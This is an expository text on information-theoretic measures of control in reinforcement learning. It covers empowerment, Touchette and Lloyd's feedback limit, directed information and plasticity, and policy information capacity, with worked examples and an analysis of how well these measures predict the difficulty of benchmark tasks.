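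Chung and colleagues tested the controller on pendulums that start hanging down. The task reward was 1 when the pendulum was within 0.1 radians of upright and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, every search method failed on every pendulum, because random plans almost never reach the top. The table shows the share of time spent upright after the swing-up phase, first for empowerment alone and then for empowerment combined with the task reward.

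| Search method | Single pendulum | Pole on a cart | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | 50% → 95% | 22% → 79% | 0% → 0% |
| Predictive sampling | 49% → 78% | 81% → 100% | 0% → 86% |
| Cross-entropy method | 59% → 100% | 76% → 99% | 3% → 46% |
| Path integral control | 23% → 93% | 24% → 60% | 0% → 0% |

The combination improved ten of the twelve cases and left the other two at zero. Its empowerment term had a weight of only 0.0001. Such a small weight can be enough because every plan that never reaches the top has a task reward of zero, so the empowerment term determines which of them ranks highest. The results also depend on the designer's goal coinciding with a state of high empowerment. When the team dropped a simulated one-legged hopper on the ground with no task reward, it got up and stayed in a crouch, which gave it more control than standing straight.

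Chung and colleagues report that the controller is very sensitive to the planning horizon, and that a longer horizon doesn't always help. The controller also needs many simulated plans, often more than a controller with a carefully designed task score does.

### What a controller gains by looking

The capacities so far measure only open-loop control, in which all actions are fixed in advance. A closed-loop controller, also called a feedback controller, chooses its actions in response to what it observes. Chung and colleagues' controller does this by replanning at every step, but the capacity it maximises does not account for this ability.

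A hallway lamp with a push-button illustrates the difference. Each press turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. Other people use the hallway, so the lamp is already on half the time when the user arrives. The user may press once or not at all. We write X for the lamp's initial state, C for the controller's choice and X′ for the final state.

Touchette and Lloyd call a system perfectly controllable from a state x if, for every final state, some control leads there with certainty. In terms of entropy, this means that a distribution over controls exists for which every final state has some chance of occurring, and for which

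H(X′|x, C) = 0

so that no uncertainty remains once we know the start and the control. When noise makes this impossible, the degree of control is I(X′; C|x), which is H(X′|x) minus the remaining uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd call that remainder, averaged over the initial states and minimised over the choice of controls, the control loss, and prove that it never exceeds the entropy of the noise. The largest value of I(X′; C|x) over all distributions of the control is one-step empowerment.

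The lamp is perfectly controllable from both states, with a full bit of control. But a user with closed eyes cannot use that control, because a press is as likely to turn the lamp on as off. A user who looks first can always make sure it ends up off, which removes the full bit of uncertainty about its state.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a general limit on what looking can contribute:

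ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

The left side is the fall in entropy, H(X) − H(X′), that a feedback controller achieves. ΔH_open is the largest fall that any open-loop controller can achieve, and I(X; C) is the information that the controller's choice carries about the initial state. For the lamp, these three values are 1, 0 and 1 bits, so the user who looks reaches the limit.

*Proof Explained* starts by grouping all the occasions on which a feedback controller chose the same control c. On these occasions, the controller did exactly what an open-loop controller that always chooses c would do, but with a different mix of initial states. The fall in entropy is therefore at most ΔH_open for each control, and also on average: H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ ΔH_open. H(X′) is at least H(X′|C), because ignoring C cannot reduce uncertainty, so the inequality still holds when H(X′) replaces H(X′|C). Adding H(X)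 − H(X|C), which is I(X; C), to both sides gives the limit: H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

The argument works only if ΔH_open is the maximum over all distributions of the initial state. *Proof Explained* describes a system whose state is a string of five binary digits. The controller names a string, and if it matches the state, the state becomes 00000. Otherwise the state becomes one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose two initial strings are equally likely. With one bit of information, a controller can always name the right one and reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0. The best open-loop controller guesses right half the time and leaves 3.48 bits, so one bit of information lowers the final entropy by 3.48 bits. The limit still holds because an open-loop controller can avoid raising the entropy for other initial distributions, which makes ΔH_open 0. The popular summary that one bit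 of observation gives at most one bit of control is therefore true only relative to this maximum.

A controller may also fail to make full use of the information it has. Suppose the user of the hallway lamp misjudges its state one time in ten. If the lamp is on half the time, the user's choice carries 0.531 bits about its state, and the entropy falls by the same amount. If the lamp is on only one time in ten, the choice still carries 0.211 bits, but the final state is just as uncertain as the initial one.

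The limit can also be used in reverse to show that a controller is observing the system. Consider a version of the string system in which a wrong guess leaves the state unchanged, so that ΔH_open is 1 bit. A controller that sees the first four digits and assumes that the fifth is 1 reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. This drop of 2.17 bits exceeds ΔH_open by 1.17 bits, so the result alone shows that the controller has at least 1.17 bits of information about the initial state. It actually has 4 bits. If all the initial strings end in 1, the entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, and the lower bound rises to 3 bits.

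*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) cites the theorem as an early step towards the question of whether successful systems must rely on an internal model of the world. The theorem can provide evidence that a controller observed the system, but not that it didn't. If the user of the hallway lamp could also cut the cable, ΔH_open would be a full bit, and we couldn't infer from a lamp that always ended up off whether the user had looked.

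In some systems, a controller needs to observe the state even to keep the uncertainty constant. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map, a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x by r x(1 − x) and produces chaotic sequences for some values of r. The controller could make only small changes to r. If small uncertainties double at each step whatever the controller does, it has to gather at least one bit per step to stop them from growing. In the simulation, a feedback controller switched on at step 50 held x near 0.74 until step 150, and the chaotic motion returned as soon as it was switched off. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the limit for a single closed-loop action. For a sequence of actions, Touchette and Lloyd count only the information that is new at each step.

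### Influence that runs forward in time

A feedback controller's actions can carry information about things they did not influence, as with the thermostat whose log can be used to predict frost. If the user of the hallway lamp always turns it off, whether they press the switch gives one bit of information about the lamp's initial state but none about its final state, which is always off.

Directed information, which Capdepuy used for agents that react to what they observe, leaves out this dependence on the past. Abel and colleagues trace it to Hans Marko's work of 1973 on two-way communication and James Massey's definition of 1990. For actions A₁, …, Aₙ and observations O₁, …, Oₙ, where each action comes just before the observation with the same number, it is

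I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to n

Each term includes only the actions up to that moment, so an agent gets no credit for copying what it has already seen.

For example, suppose a light comes on or stays off at random at each of two steps, and the agent has a lever that doesn't affect the light. The agent leaves the lever alone at the first step, then pulls it at the second if the light was on at the first. The mutual information between actions and observations is 1 bit, since the second action matches the first observation. The directed information is 0 from actions to observations and 1 bit from observations to actions.

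Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that the mutual information between actions and observations is exactly the sum of the directed information from actions to observations and the directed information from observations to actions. Abel and colleagues extended both the definition of directed information and this conservation law to arbitrary stretches of time, so one can ask how an agent's actions in one hour influenced its observations in the next. Their version also conditions on the earlier history to remove common causes from before the chosen period.

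Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information from actions to observations that any agent in a given set can achieve. The set can include agents that react to what they observe. Abel and colleagues show that this measure reduces to the original one by Klyubin and colleagues when the set contains only open-loop agents and the outcome is the final observation.

### Plasticity and its conflict with empowerment

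Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions. It measures how much the agent's behaviour responds to what it observes. An agent that follows a fixed script has no plasticity. Formally, the agent and its environment are interchangeable, because each receives symbols and responds with symbols. The agent's plasticity is therefore the environment's empowerment over the agent. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, each of whom is the other's environment. A player with more chips has more possible bets, and so more ways to influence the opponent.

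Their main theorem limits the sum of the two quantities. For a particular agent and environment, and for n actions and n observations in the same period,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n × log₂(the number of possible actions or observations, whichever is smaller)

By the conservation law, the sum is the total information that actions and observations share, which cannot exceed the entropy of either. The printed theorem counts b − a steps from step a to step b, which would make the limit zero for a single step. The limit above counts all b − a + 1 steps. Empowerment here is measured for a single given agent, with no maximisation.

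The part of an action that an observation determines cannot also be a free choice, as the hallway lamp shows. The choice between pressing and not pressing holds at most one bit. If the user always wants the lamp off, the initial state determines the choice, so plasticity is 1 bit and empowerment is 0. If the user wants the lamp on or off with equal probability, and looks before pressing, the choice is independent of the initial state, so plasticity is 0 and empowerment is 1 bit.

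The user who always turns the lamp off has zero empowerment in this sense because of a fixed preference, but could have chosen otherwise, so zero empowerment here doesn't mean that attentive agents are weak. Touchette and Lloyd's limit concerns how much uncertainty a controller can remove, and observation helps the controller remove more.

The conflict also affects only agents near the limit. Hadi notes in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, a report on a talk by Abel, that an agent with little plasticity and little empowerment can increase either without losing the other. The talk included two experiments with a program that learns which of two slot machines pays better. As the program made more of its choices at random, its plasticity fell, reaching zero when all were random. The program tried both machines when it started with optimistic expectations about them, and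 stayed with one when it started with pessimistic expectations. It had more empowerment in the first case. Abel suggested that good exploration alternates between empowerment and plasticity, first causing varied outcomes and then responding to them. The theorem allows this, because it applies to each period separately.

*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* tests agents that maximise plasticity alone. In a test with two states and two actions, where the actions had an effect in only one state, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. It had learned to take one fixed action in each state, so its actions added no information beyond the states themselves. In a larger test, the agent could cross a bridge to a room where it moved freely or to one where every action sent it to a random place. It chose the random room, which offered the most unpredictable observations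 to react to. Maximising plasticity therefore doesn't ensure that the agent learns anything useful.

Directed information is also limited, because it cannot distinguish a user who looks at the lamp and gets the result they want from one who tosses a coin to decide whether to press the button, without looking. The second user also scores a full bit, because anyone who knows the initial state can work out the effect of the press. The information that the user's policy carries about the final state does distinguish them. It is 1 bit if the policy is equally likely to be "make sure the lamp is on" or "make sure it is off", and zero if the policy is "press" or "don't press".

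## A five-state decision process: sampling policies to estimate control over the return

The user who decides in advance whether the hallway lamp should end up on or off has only two policies, so we can calculate in one line how much information the policy carries about the lamp. A neural network has infinitely many possible weight settings, and for most tasks nobody can write down the probability of each return under each setting. We can still draw some weights at random, run the network and record the returns.

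### Random weight guessing

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, did this for five standard test tasks to see how hard they are. They drew each weight of a small network from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) rather than training the network, because any learning method would bias the comparison. They then ran the network for 20 episodes and recorded each episode's total reward. They repeated this with 10,000 networks in each of three sizes, from no hidden layer to two hidden layers of four units. Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues had guessed weights in the same way in 2001 to show that some popular tests for sequence-learning networks were trivial.

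CartPole, one of the five tasks, has a pole hinged on a cart and gives one point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. The task counts as solved at an average score of 195. More than 3% of the networks without a hidden layer, which have eight weights, reached this average. At a rate of 3%, finding a solution takes 33 guesses on average, and 100 guesses include at least one solution 95% of the time. Oller and colleagues conclude that CartPole is too easy to be a good test of sophisticated learning methods.

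The returns varied because some networks were better than others, and because the cart and pole start each episode in a slightly different position, so a single network could do well in one episode and badly in the next. The worst networks failed and the best succeeded from every start, while the returns of those in between varied widely. Oller and colleagues plotted both kinds of variation and chose not to reduce them to a single number.

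### Policy information capacity

Furuta and colleagues do reduce them to a single number, the policy information capacity (PIC):

I(R;Θ) = H(R) − H(R|Θ)

The first entropy covers all networks and episodes, and the second is the average for the episodes of a single network. The procedure for estimating PIC is:

1. Draw N parameter vectors θ₁, …, θ_N from the prior p(θ).
2. Run M episodes with each vector, without any training, and record the returns.
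3. Divide the range from the lowest to the highest recorded return into B equal bins.
4. For each vector θᵢ, compute p̂(b|θᵢ), the share of its M returns that fall in bin b. Average these shares over all the vectors to get p̂(b).
5. Compute the entropy of p̂(b), and subtract the average entropy of the individual distributions p̂(b|θᵢ).

The last step, written out, is

PIC ≈ −Σ_b p̂(b) ln p̂(b) + (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_b p̂(b|θᵢ) ln p̂(b|θᵢ)

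Suppose three networks each run for four episodes. The first always scores 10, the second scores 10 twice and 50 twice, and the third always scores 50. Over all twelve episodes, the two scores are equally common, so the marginal entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The second network's returns also have an entropy of 0.693 nats, and the other two networks' returns have none, so the average entropy per network is 0.231 nats. The PIC is the marginal entropy minus this average, or 0.462 nats.

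The procedure only needs entropies of the return, which is a single number per episode. It never has to estimate a distribution over a network's weights, which can number in the thousands. Furuta and colleagues prefer entropy to the variance of returns, which describes a distribution poorly when the returns form several separate clusters.

PIC does not depend on which returns are good, just as with the switch whose wires are crossed. It also does not depend on how far apart the two scores are, as long as they fall in different bins.

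### Policy-optimal information capacity

For policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), the outcome O is 1 if the episode counts as optimal and 0 otherwise. An episode τ with return r counts as optimal with probability

p(O=1|τ) = exp((r − r_max)/η)

Here r_max is the highest return possible in the task, and η is a positive number called the temperature. An episode with the highest return always counts as optimal. One that falls short by η counts as optimal with probability 37%, and one that falls short by 3η with probability 5%. The idea comes from a branch of reinforcement learning that treats the search for good actions as statistical inference.

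POIC is I(O;Θ), and the episodes already recorded are enough to estimate it. For each parameter vector, one averages the probability above over its M episodes:

p̂ᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ exp((rᵢⱼ − r_max)/η)

Let p̂ be the average of all the p̂ᵢ, and let h(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p) be the entropy of an event with probability p. Then

POIC ≈ h(p̂) − (1/N) Σᵢ h(p̂ᵢ)

This needs no bins, because O has only two values, but it does need a value for r_max. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) sets r_max to the return of an optimal policy or the highest return in the sample, whichever is larger.

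The temperature η is arbitrary, but its value affects the POIC. If η is very large, almost every episode counts as optimal, and if it is very small, almost none may, so in both cases O hardly varies and carries little information. Furuta and colleagues therefore use a numerical optimiser to find the η that gives the highest POIC for each task.

Unlike PIC, POIC distinguishes good returns from bad ones. Suppose the highest return in a task is 1,000. The prior contains two equally likely policies, one that always scores 0 and one that always scores 10. The return reveals which policy was used, so PIC is 0.693 nats. POIC is below 0.00001 nats, even at the temperature that maximizes it, because both policies are about equally far from optimal.

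POIC cannot exceed ln 2 because O has only two values. It also cannot exceed the exact PIC because O depends on the parameters only through the return.

### Three horizons

Furuta and colleagues tried both measures on a deterministic process small enough to check by hand, with five states and two actions. The agent starts in s₁ and has to move along the chain s₁, s₂, s₄, s₅ by choosing the right action at each step. If it enters s₃, it cannot leave. With horizon 1, the agent takes one step and receives a reward of 1 for reaching s₂. With horizon 2, it must reach s₄ in two steps to receive the reward, and with horizon 3, it must reach s₅ in three. Every other state gives 0, so the return is always 0 or 1.

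The policy has three parameters. Each state has a vector s of three numbers, and the agent takes the first action with probability

σ(θᵀs) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θᵀs))

where θᵀs is the sum of the parameters, each multiplied by the matching number in s. The vector of s₁ is (1, 0, 0), so only θ₁ affects the first choice. In s₂, whose vector is (0, 1, 0), only θ₂ matters, and in s₄, with (1, 1, 1), the sum of all three does. A parameter of 0 makes the agent choose like a fair coin, and a large positive or negative one makes it choose almost the same way every time.

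Furuta and colleagues drew 1,000 parameter vectors from a standard normal prior and ran 1,000 episodes with each. The score in the table is the average return, rescaled so that the worst sampled policy gets 0 and the best gets 1.

| Horizon | Score of random policies | PIC (nats) | POIC (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.253 | 0.064 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.112 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

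Both measures fall as the task gets harder for a random policy. But the sample has to be large. Furuta and colleagues could not estimate POIC properly with 100 vectors and 100 episodes per vector.

A one-dimensional integral gives the exact value for horizon 1. The agent succeeds with probability σ(θ₁) or 1 − σ(θ₁), depending on which action is the right one, and by symmetry the result is the same. Averaged over the prior, the probability of success is one half, so the marginal entropy is ln 2. The PIC is

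ln 2 − ∫ φ(θ₁) h(σ(θ₁)) dθ₁ = 0.693 − 0.599 = 0.094 nats

where φ is the standard normal density. Estimates from 1,000 random vectors scatter around this value with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the reported 0.087 is low by about two standard deviations.

For horizon 2, the agent has to make two right choices, which depend on separate parameters. Averaged over policies, the probability of success is a quarter, so the return has an entropy of 0.562 nats. The average entropy for a given policy is 0.498 nats, and the difference of 0.064 agrees with the reported value. The longer horizon makes the return slightly more predictable for a given policy, but PIC still falls because success becomes rare, which reduces the overall entropy of the return by more.

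POIC should equal PIC in this process because the best temperature is close to zero, where O is the same as the return. A failed episode counts as optimal with probability exp(−1/η), where η is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, this probability is 37%, which makes O a less reliable indicator of the return and reduces the information at horizon 1 from 0.094 to 0.042 nats. At 0.1, it is 0.005%, and almost no information is lost. The small gaps between the two columns in the table come from the estimation.

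### How the prior changes the result

The value of 0.094 nats belongs to the standard normal prior as much as to the task. The same integral for other standard deviations, still with a mean of 0, gives:

| Standard deviation of the prior | PIC at horizon 1 (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.231 |
| 5 | 0.451 |
| 10 | 0.565 |

A narrow prior contains only policies that choose almost at random, so the parameters barely affect the return. A wide prior contains mostly decisive policies, some of which nearly always succeed while the others nearly always fail. PIC approaches ln 2 as the prior widens. The environment is the same in every row, and all the noise comes from the policies.

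Moving the mean of the prior also lowers PIC. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the agent takes the first action in s₁ with an average probability of 93%. Nearly all the sampled policies are then good or nearly all are bad, depending on whether that action is the right one. PIC is 0.029 nats in both cases, so a low PIC can mean either that almost every sampled policy succeeds or that almost every one fails.

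Furuta and colleagues varied the prior for horizon 3 and compared the measures with the score of random policies. The correlation between PIC and the score was 0.95 when they changed the prior's mean and 0.78 when they changed its width. For the marginal entropy H(R) alone, the correlation was 0.99 when they changed the mean and −0.83 when they changed the width. The variety of returns can therefore fall as the score rises, and in this experiment subtracting the unpredictable part made the correlation positive.

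Oller and colleagues, by contrast, found that uniform and normal distributions of weights gave nearly the same results, and they saw no need to tune the scale. This is partly because their networks always take the action with the highest output in tasks with discrete actions, such as CartPole. In a network with no hidden layer and no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), doubling all the weights never changes which output is highest. If the five-state agent also took the first action whenever θᵀs was positive, PIC at horizon 1 would be ln 2 for every width in the table.

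Their results show that other features of the prior do matter. In MountainCar, a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and it scores −200 if it never reaches the top. Among networks with no hidden layer, the 99.9th percentile of the average score was −144 without bias terms and −200 with them. Adding bias terms changes which behaviours are common in the sample, even though the task and the distribution of each weight stay the same.

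Furuta and colleagues call the dependence on p(θ) the biggest limitation of their measures. They interpret this prior as the area that a learning algorithm searches. Training moves this area, so a value computed before training may not describe its later stages. Nkhumise and colleagues add that if good policies are rare, the prior is likely to cover mostly bad ones. If none of the sampled policies ever earns a reward, the estimated PIC is zero, however much control a trained agent would have.

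### Empowerment from the same episodes

Empowerment is a capacity, so it does not depend on how often each policy occurs. In *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016) call a capacity "potential" influence, in contrast to "factual" influence, which is measured under the current distribution of inputs. In their hypothetical city, smoking always causes lung cancer but hardly anyone smokes, so smoking has large potential influence but little factual influence.

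The recorded episodes are also enough to estimate the capacity. Each sampled vector θᵢ becomes one input of a channel, and the shares p̂(b|θᵢ) form its row in the table of probabilities. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm then runs as it did for action sequences, starting with a weight of 1/N on every vector and shifting weight towards vectors with distinctive returns.

The first round weights all policies equally, so its result is exactly the estimated PIC, and no later round can lower that value. *Maximal-Capacity Discrete Memoryless Channel Identification* (2024) uses the same two stages for any unknown channel. It tests every input equally often, then optimises the input distribution. With binned returns, the computation per round grows in proportion to the number of policies times the number of bins. In the version that Jung and colleagues used for continuous states, it grows with the square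 of the number of inputs.

At horizon 1, the capacity is easy to predict because only the two most extreme policies in the sample affect it. Gao and colleagues show that an input adds nothing to the capacity if its outcomes have the same distribution as a random mixture of other inputs. For example, a policy that succeeds half the time is equivalent to tossing a coin between one that nearly always succeeds and one that nearly always fails. Among 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, the lowest and highest values of θ₁ are typically about −3.2 and 3.2, which correspond to success rates of 4% and 96%. With half the weight on each, the capacity is about 0.53 nats, more than five times the PIC of 0.094.

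How close the capacity gets to ln 2 depends on how extreme the parameters can be. If θ₁ can be anything between −5 and 5, the capacity is 0.653 nats, and between −10 and 10 it is 0.693 nats to three decimals. With no limit on θ₁, the capacity comes arbitrarily close to ln 2 nats, or one bit, although no finite θ₁ makes the choice completely certain.

These values follow from the definitions, and Furuta and colleagues did not compute them. They did test a version of their measures with a maximum, but only over 56 priors, which differed in network size, weight distribution and whether the network had bias terms. For CartPole, the highest PIC among the 56 was 1.363 nats, compared with 1.227 for the whole collection. Apart from estimation error, such a maximum is a lower bound on the capacity, because the best distribution over individual policies is unlikely to be one of the 56.

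The capacity also approaches ln 2 at horizons 2 and 3, because large parameters can make the agent almost always follow the chain or almost always walk into the trap, and θ₃ can set the choice in s₄ either way. As the normal prior widens at horizon 2, however, PIC approaches 0.562 nats rather than ln 2 ≈ 0.693, because even an extremely wide prior contains only one successful policy in four. PIC therefore depends on how rare successful policies are, while the capacity depends only on whether they exist. The capacity is useless for judging how hard a task is to learn in this process, because it is the same at all three horizons.

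Maximising also makes errors in the data more harmful. Suppose the parameters have no effect, and every episode has a 50% chance of success under every policy. With 1,000 policies and 20 episodes each, the estimated PIC is about 0.026 nats instead of zero. The luckiest policy will typically have about 17 successes and the unluckiest about 3. The algorithm puts all the weight on such extremes and returns about 0.27 nats, ten times as much. With 1,000 episodes per policy, the false capacity drops to about 0.005 nats. Using too many bins also inflates both mutual information and capacity, as *Single-cell measurement quality in bits* notes for measurements on living cells. One remedy is to choose the weights using half of the episodes and compute the information from the other half. In the example with 20 episodes, this would remove most of the false result.

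The best weights may also not be unique. According to *Maximal-Capacity Discrete Memoryless Channel Identification*, two optimal input distributions can use entirely different inputs, although they always produce the same distribution of outcomes. A policy that receives no weight can therefore still be useful.

Choosing the best temperature η changes how close to the maximum a return must be to count as optimal. The resulting POIC is still not a capacity, because a capacity is maximized over the distribution of policies for a fixed definition of the outcome, and changing η leaves that distribution as it was. If the prior contains only one policy, POIC is zero at every temperature, even in a task where other policies would give full control. At horizon 1, the best temperature raises POIC to 0.094 nats at most, because the policies still follow the standard normal prior.

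### Telling two policies apart

Furuta and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why a high PIC should make a task easier. Random search and evolutionary algorithms repeatedly have to decide which of two policies is better. Suppose they run each policy for n episodes and keep the one with the higher average return. Proposition 1 limits the probability of choosing wrongly, assuming that each policy's returns have a normal distribution:

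P(wrong choice) ≤ E[exp(−πe n ((μ₁ − μ₂) / (exp(H₁) + exp(H₂)))²)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the expected returns of the two policies, H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of their returns in nats, and E is the average over the random draw of both policies. The limit is low if the expected returns are far apart and each policy's returns are predictable.

The proof starts from a standard bound on how far the average of normally distributed numbers can stray from its expected value. For a given pair of policies with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it yields

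exp(−(n/2) × ((μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₁ + σ₂))²)

The entropy of a normal distribution is ln(σ√(2πe)), so exp(H) is proportional to the standard deviation, and substituting exp(H) gives the proposition. If the expected returns differ by 10 and both standard deviations are 10, the upper limit on the probability of a wrong choice after eight episodes is 37%. The actual probability is 2.3%, well below this limit.

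PIC itself does not appear in the formula. Furuta and colleagues argue that a high PIC requires returns that vary widely between policies and little within each one, which suggests that the policies' expected returns are far apart. This is plausible but doesn't always hold. In the five-state process, the returns are 0 or 1, so the assumption of normal distributions fails. Normal distributions don't guarantee the conclusion either. Suppose two equally likely policies both have an expected return of 50, with standard deviations of 1 and 1,000. You can nearly always tell from a single return which policy produced it, so PIC is close to 0.69 nats, even though neither policy is better than the other.

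## Thirteen benchmark tasks: do the estimates predict how hard a task is to learn?

Theory doesn't guarantee that a high PIC makes a task easier, so the link has to be tested by experiment. In 2021, Furuta and colleagues compared PIC and POIC with the results of learning algorithms on thirteen simulated control tasks, most of them standard benchmarks at the time. Five were classic problems such as CartPole and swinging up a pendulum. In another five, the program had to make a simulated body with up to 17 controls run or walk. The last three, from DeepMind's Control Suite, were a running cheetah, an arm that reaches for a target, and a cup that catches a ball.

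The prior was a mixture of 56 kinds of network, covering every combination of seven architectures, from no hidden layer to two hidden layers of 64 units, and four weight distributions, with and without bias terms. For each kind, Furuta and colleagues drew 1,000 weight vectors and ran 1,000 episodes with each vector, for a total of 56 million episodes per task. They sorted the returns into 100,000 bins.

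### Scoring the difficulty of a task

Difficulty has no agreed unit, so Furuta and colleagues measured how well a varied collection of learning algorithms did on average. For each classic task, they trained 23 configurations of standard methods. For the other tasks, they combined their own runs of three algorithms with published results, which gave 10 to 17 results per task. The score is

(average return of the algorithms − lowest random return) / (highest return − lowest random return)

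where the random returns come from the untrained networks, and the highest return may come from either source. A high score means an easy task. In CartPole, the algorithms averaged 194.2 out of 200 points, for a score of 0.970.

The score depends heavily on the worst untrained networks. In the continuous version of MountainCar, the car gains 100 points for reaching the top and loses points for using its engine. Of the 23 configurations, 16 ended with a return of zero, which is what a car gets by standing still. The task nevertheless scored 0.566, more than HalfCheetah. The published figures imply that the worst random networks had returns of roughly −100, so a return of zero gives a score of about 0.5.

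| Task | Score | POIC (nats) | PIC (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.970 | 0.153 | 1.227 |
| Acrobot | 0.759 | 0.107 | 0.551 |
| Ball in cup | 0.752 | 0.0191 | 0.367 |
| Pendulum | 0.710 | 0.0051 | 3.708 |
| Reacher (easy) | 0.691 | 0.0078 | 0.594 |
| Hopper | 0.619 | 0.00011 | 3.572 |
| Cheetah run | 0.597 | 0.00031 | 2.635 |
| Walker2d | 0.583 | 0.00010 | 2.211 |
| Ant | 0.575 | 0.00075 | 1.767 |
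| MountainCar (continuous) | 0.566 | 0.0301 | 5.953 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.523 | 0.00017 | 2.488 |
| MountainCar | 0.491 | 0.00036 | 0.019 |
| Humanoid | 0.466 | 0.00005 | 2.792 |

POIC had a correlation of 0.807 with the score. If the two were unrelated, a correlation this strong would arise in about one test in a thousand. The correlation was 0.372 for the variance of returns and −0.295 for PIC. PIC's negative correlation is the opposite of what the theory suggests, but with only thirteen tasks, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The number of separate controls had a stronger correlation than either, at −0.544.

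Furuta and colleagues also tried a second score, based on the average return of the untrained networks instead of the algorithms. PIC correlated with it at 0.401 and POIC at only 0.121. The second score correlated with the first at just 0.139, so the performance of a typical random network is a poor predictor of how well a trained one will do.

### How much thirteen tasks can show

For thirteen independent tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.807 runs from 0.46 to 0.94. These tasks are not fully independent, because the two versions of MountainCar use the same hill and two other tasks involve a running cheetah.

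CartPole has both the highest POIC and the highest score, and the correlation depends heavily on it. When Furuta and colleagues removed the three tasks with the highest POIC, the correlation stayed at 0.780. But if we remove only CartPole and recalculate from the published values, the correlation drops to 0.55 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. The continuous MountainCar task, which has a high POIC and a low score, then has more influence on the correlation. A rank correlation, which ignores the distances between values and is less sensitive to outliers, is 0.67 for all thirteen tasks.

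POIC mainly separates the six running and walking tasks, where it is below 0.001 nats, from the others, most of which have higher values and higher scores. Within the six, the correlation is only about 0.27, although six tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. The test therefore supports using POIC to recognise tasks that random networks sometimes solve, but gives little reason to trust its ranking of harder ones.

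Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) ran a larger test of another measure in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, using 155 deterministic tasks from Atari games, Procgen game levels and small grid worlds. The effective horizon is roughly how many steps ahead a program must search exhaustively before it can estimate the value of the remaining steps by acting at random. They compared it with the number of training steps an algorithm needed to find an optimal policy. Among the tasks that the algorithms solved, the rank correlation was 0.81 for PPO, which improves a policy in small steps, and 0.74 for DQN, which learns the value of each action. The two algorithms' training times had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, so the effective horizon predicted an algorithm's training time about as well as running the other algorithm did. However, calculating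 it requires a complete table of the task's states, which is unavailable for most robots.

All thirteen tasks in the 2021 test gave the agent a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) gave DQN either such a list or an image of the same situation, and DQN's performance differed substantially between the two. They then tried to predict this performance from three measures of the underlying decision process, the type of task and the type of observation. Across four types of task, the predictions explained only 9% of the variation in performance. PIC and POIC can reflect the form of the observations because they are calculated by running networks on those observations, but Furuta and colleagues left tests with images to future work.

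### Comparing versions of one task

Comparing versions of a single task avoids differences in bodies and reward scales. Furuta and colleagues made twelve versions of CartPole with different amounts of noise in the starting position and the motion. The algorithms' scores correlated with POIC at 0.860, with the variance of returns at 0.783 and with PIC at 0.613. However, the scores ranged only from 0.820 to 0.886.

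They also tracked the measures during training with an evolution strategy, which repeatedly moves the centre of the prior towards better policies. In the five-state process with horizon 3, learning was faster from a prior centred on 0, where both measures were high, than from priors centred on −3, −4 or −5, where they were low. In several benchmark tasks, the measures rose while performance was improving and fell once it stopped.

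Another test concerned reward shaping, in which a designer changes the reward to make learning easier. In Reacher, an arm moves towards a target, and in Pointmaze, a point moves through a maze to a goal. Furuta and colleagues wrote sixteen reward functions for each, in four families:

- a penalty proportional to the distance, measured along the axes;
- a penalty proportional to the straight-line distance;
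- a reward of β/(γ + distance), which rises steeply near the target;
- a sparse penalty of 1 for every step spent farther than ε from the target.

They estimated PIC and POIC with small random networks, then trained PPO for 500,000 steps with five random seeds. In both tasks, PIC and POIC correlated positively with PPO's normalised score, and the correlations were significant at the 5% level. The published values for Reacher give a correlation of about 0.77 for PIC and 0.54 for POIC.

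But only eight of the sixteen functions are effectively distinct, because many differ just by a constant factor, which leaves the true PIC and POIC unchanged. In Reacher, the four versions of the axis-distance penalty have PICs between 0.791 and 0.798. Treating these variants as separate cases makes the results look more certain than they are. In Pointmaze, the published PICs for the four sparse rewards match PPO's scores to the last digit, probably because of a copying error, so readers cannot check the PIC correlation there from the table.

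The measures can also disagree about a reward. In Reacher, PPO did best with the sparse penalty that had the widest target zone. This reward had the highest POIC, but its PIC was 0.561, lower than for any of the distance penalties. Both measures also concern only how easy the given reward is to optimise. A wide target zone is easy to reach, but it may be useless to a designer who needs the arm to be precise.

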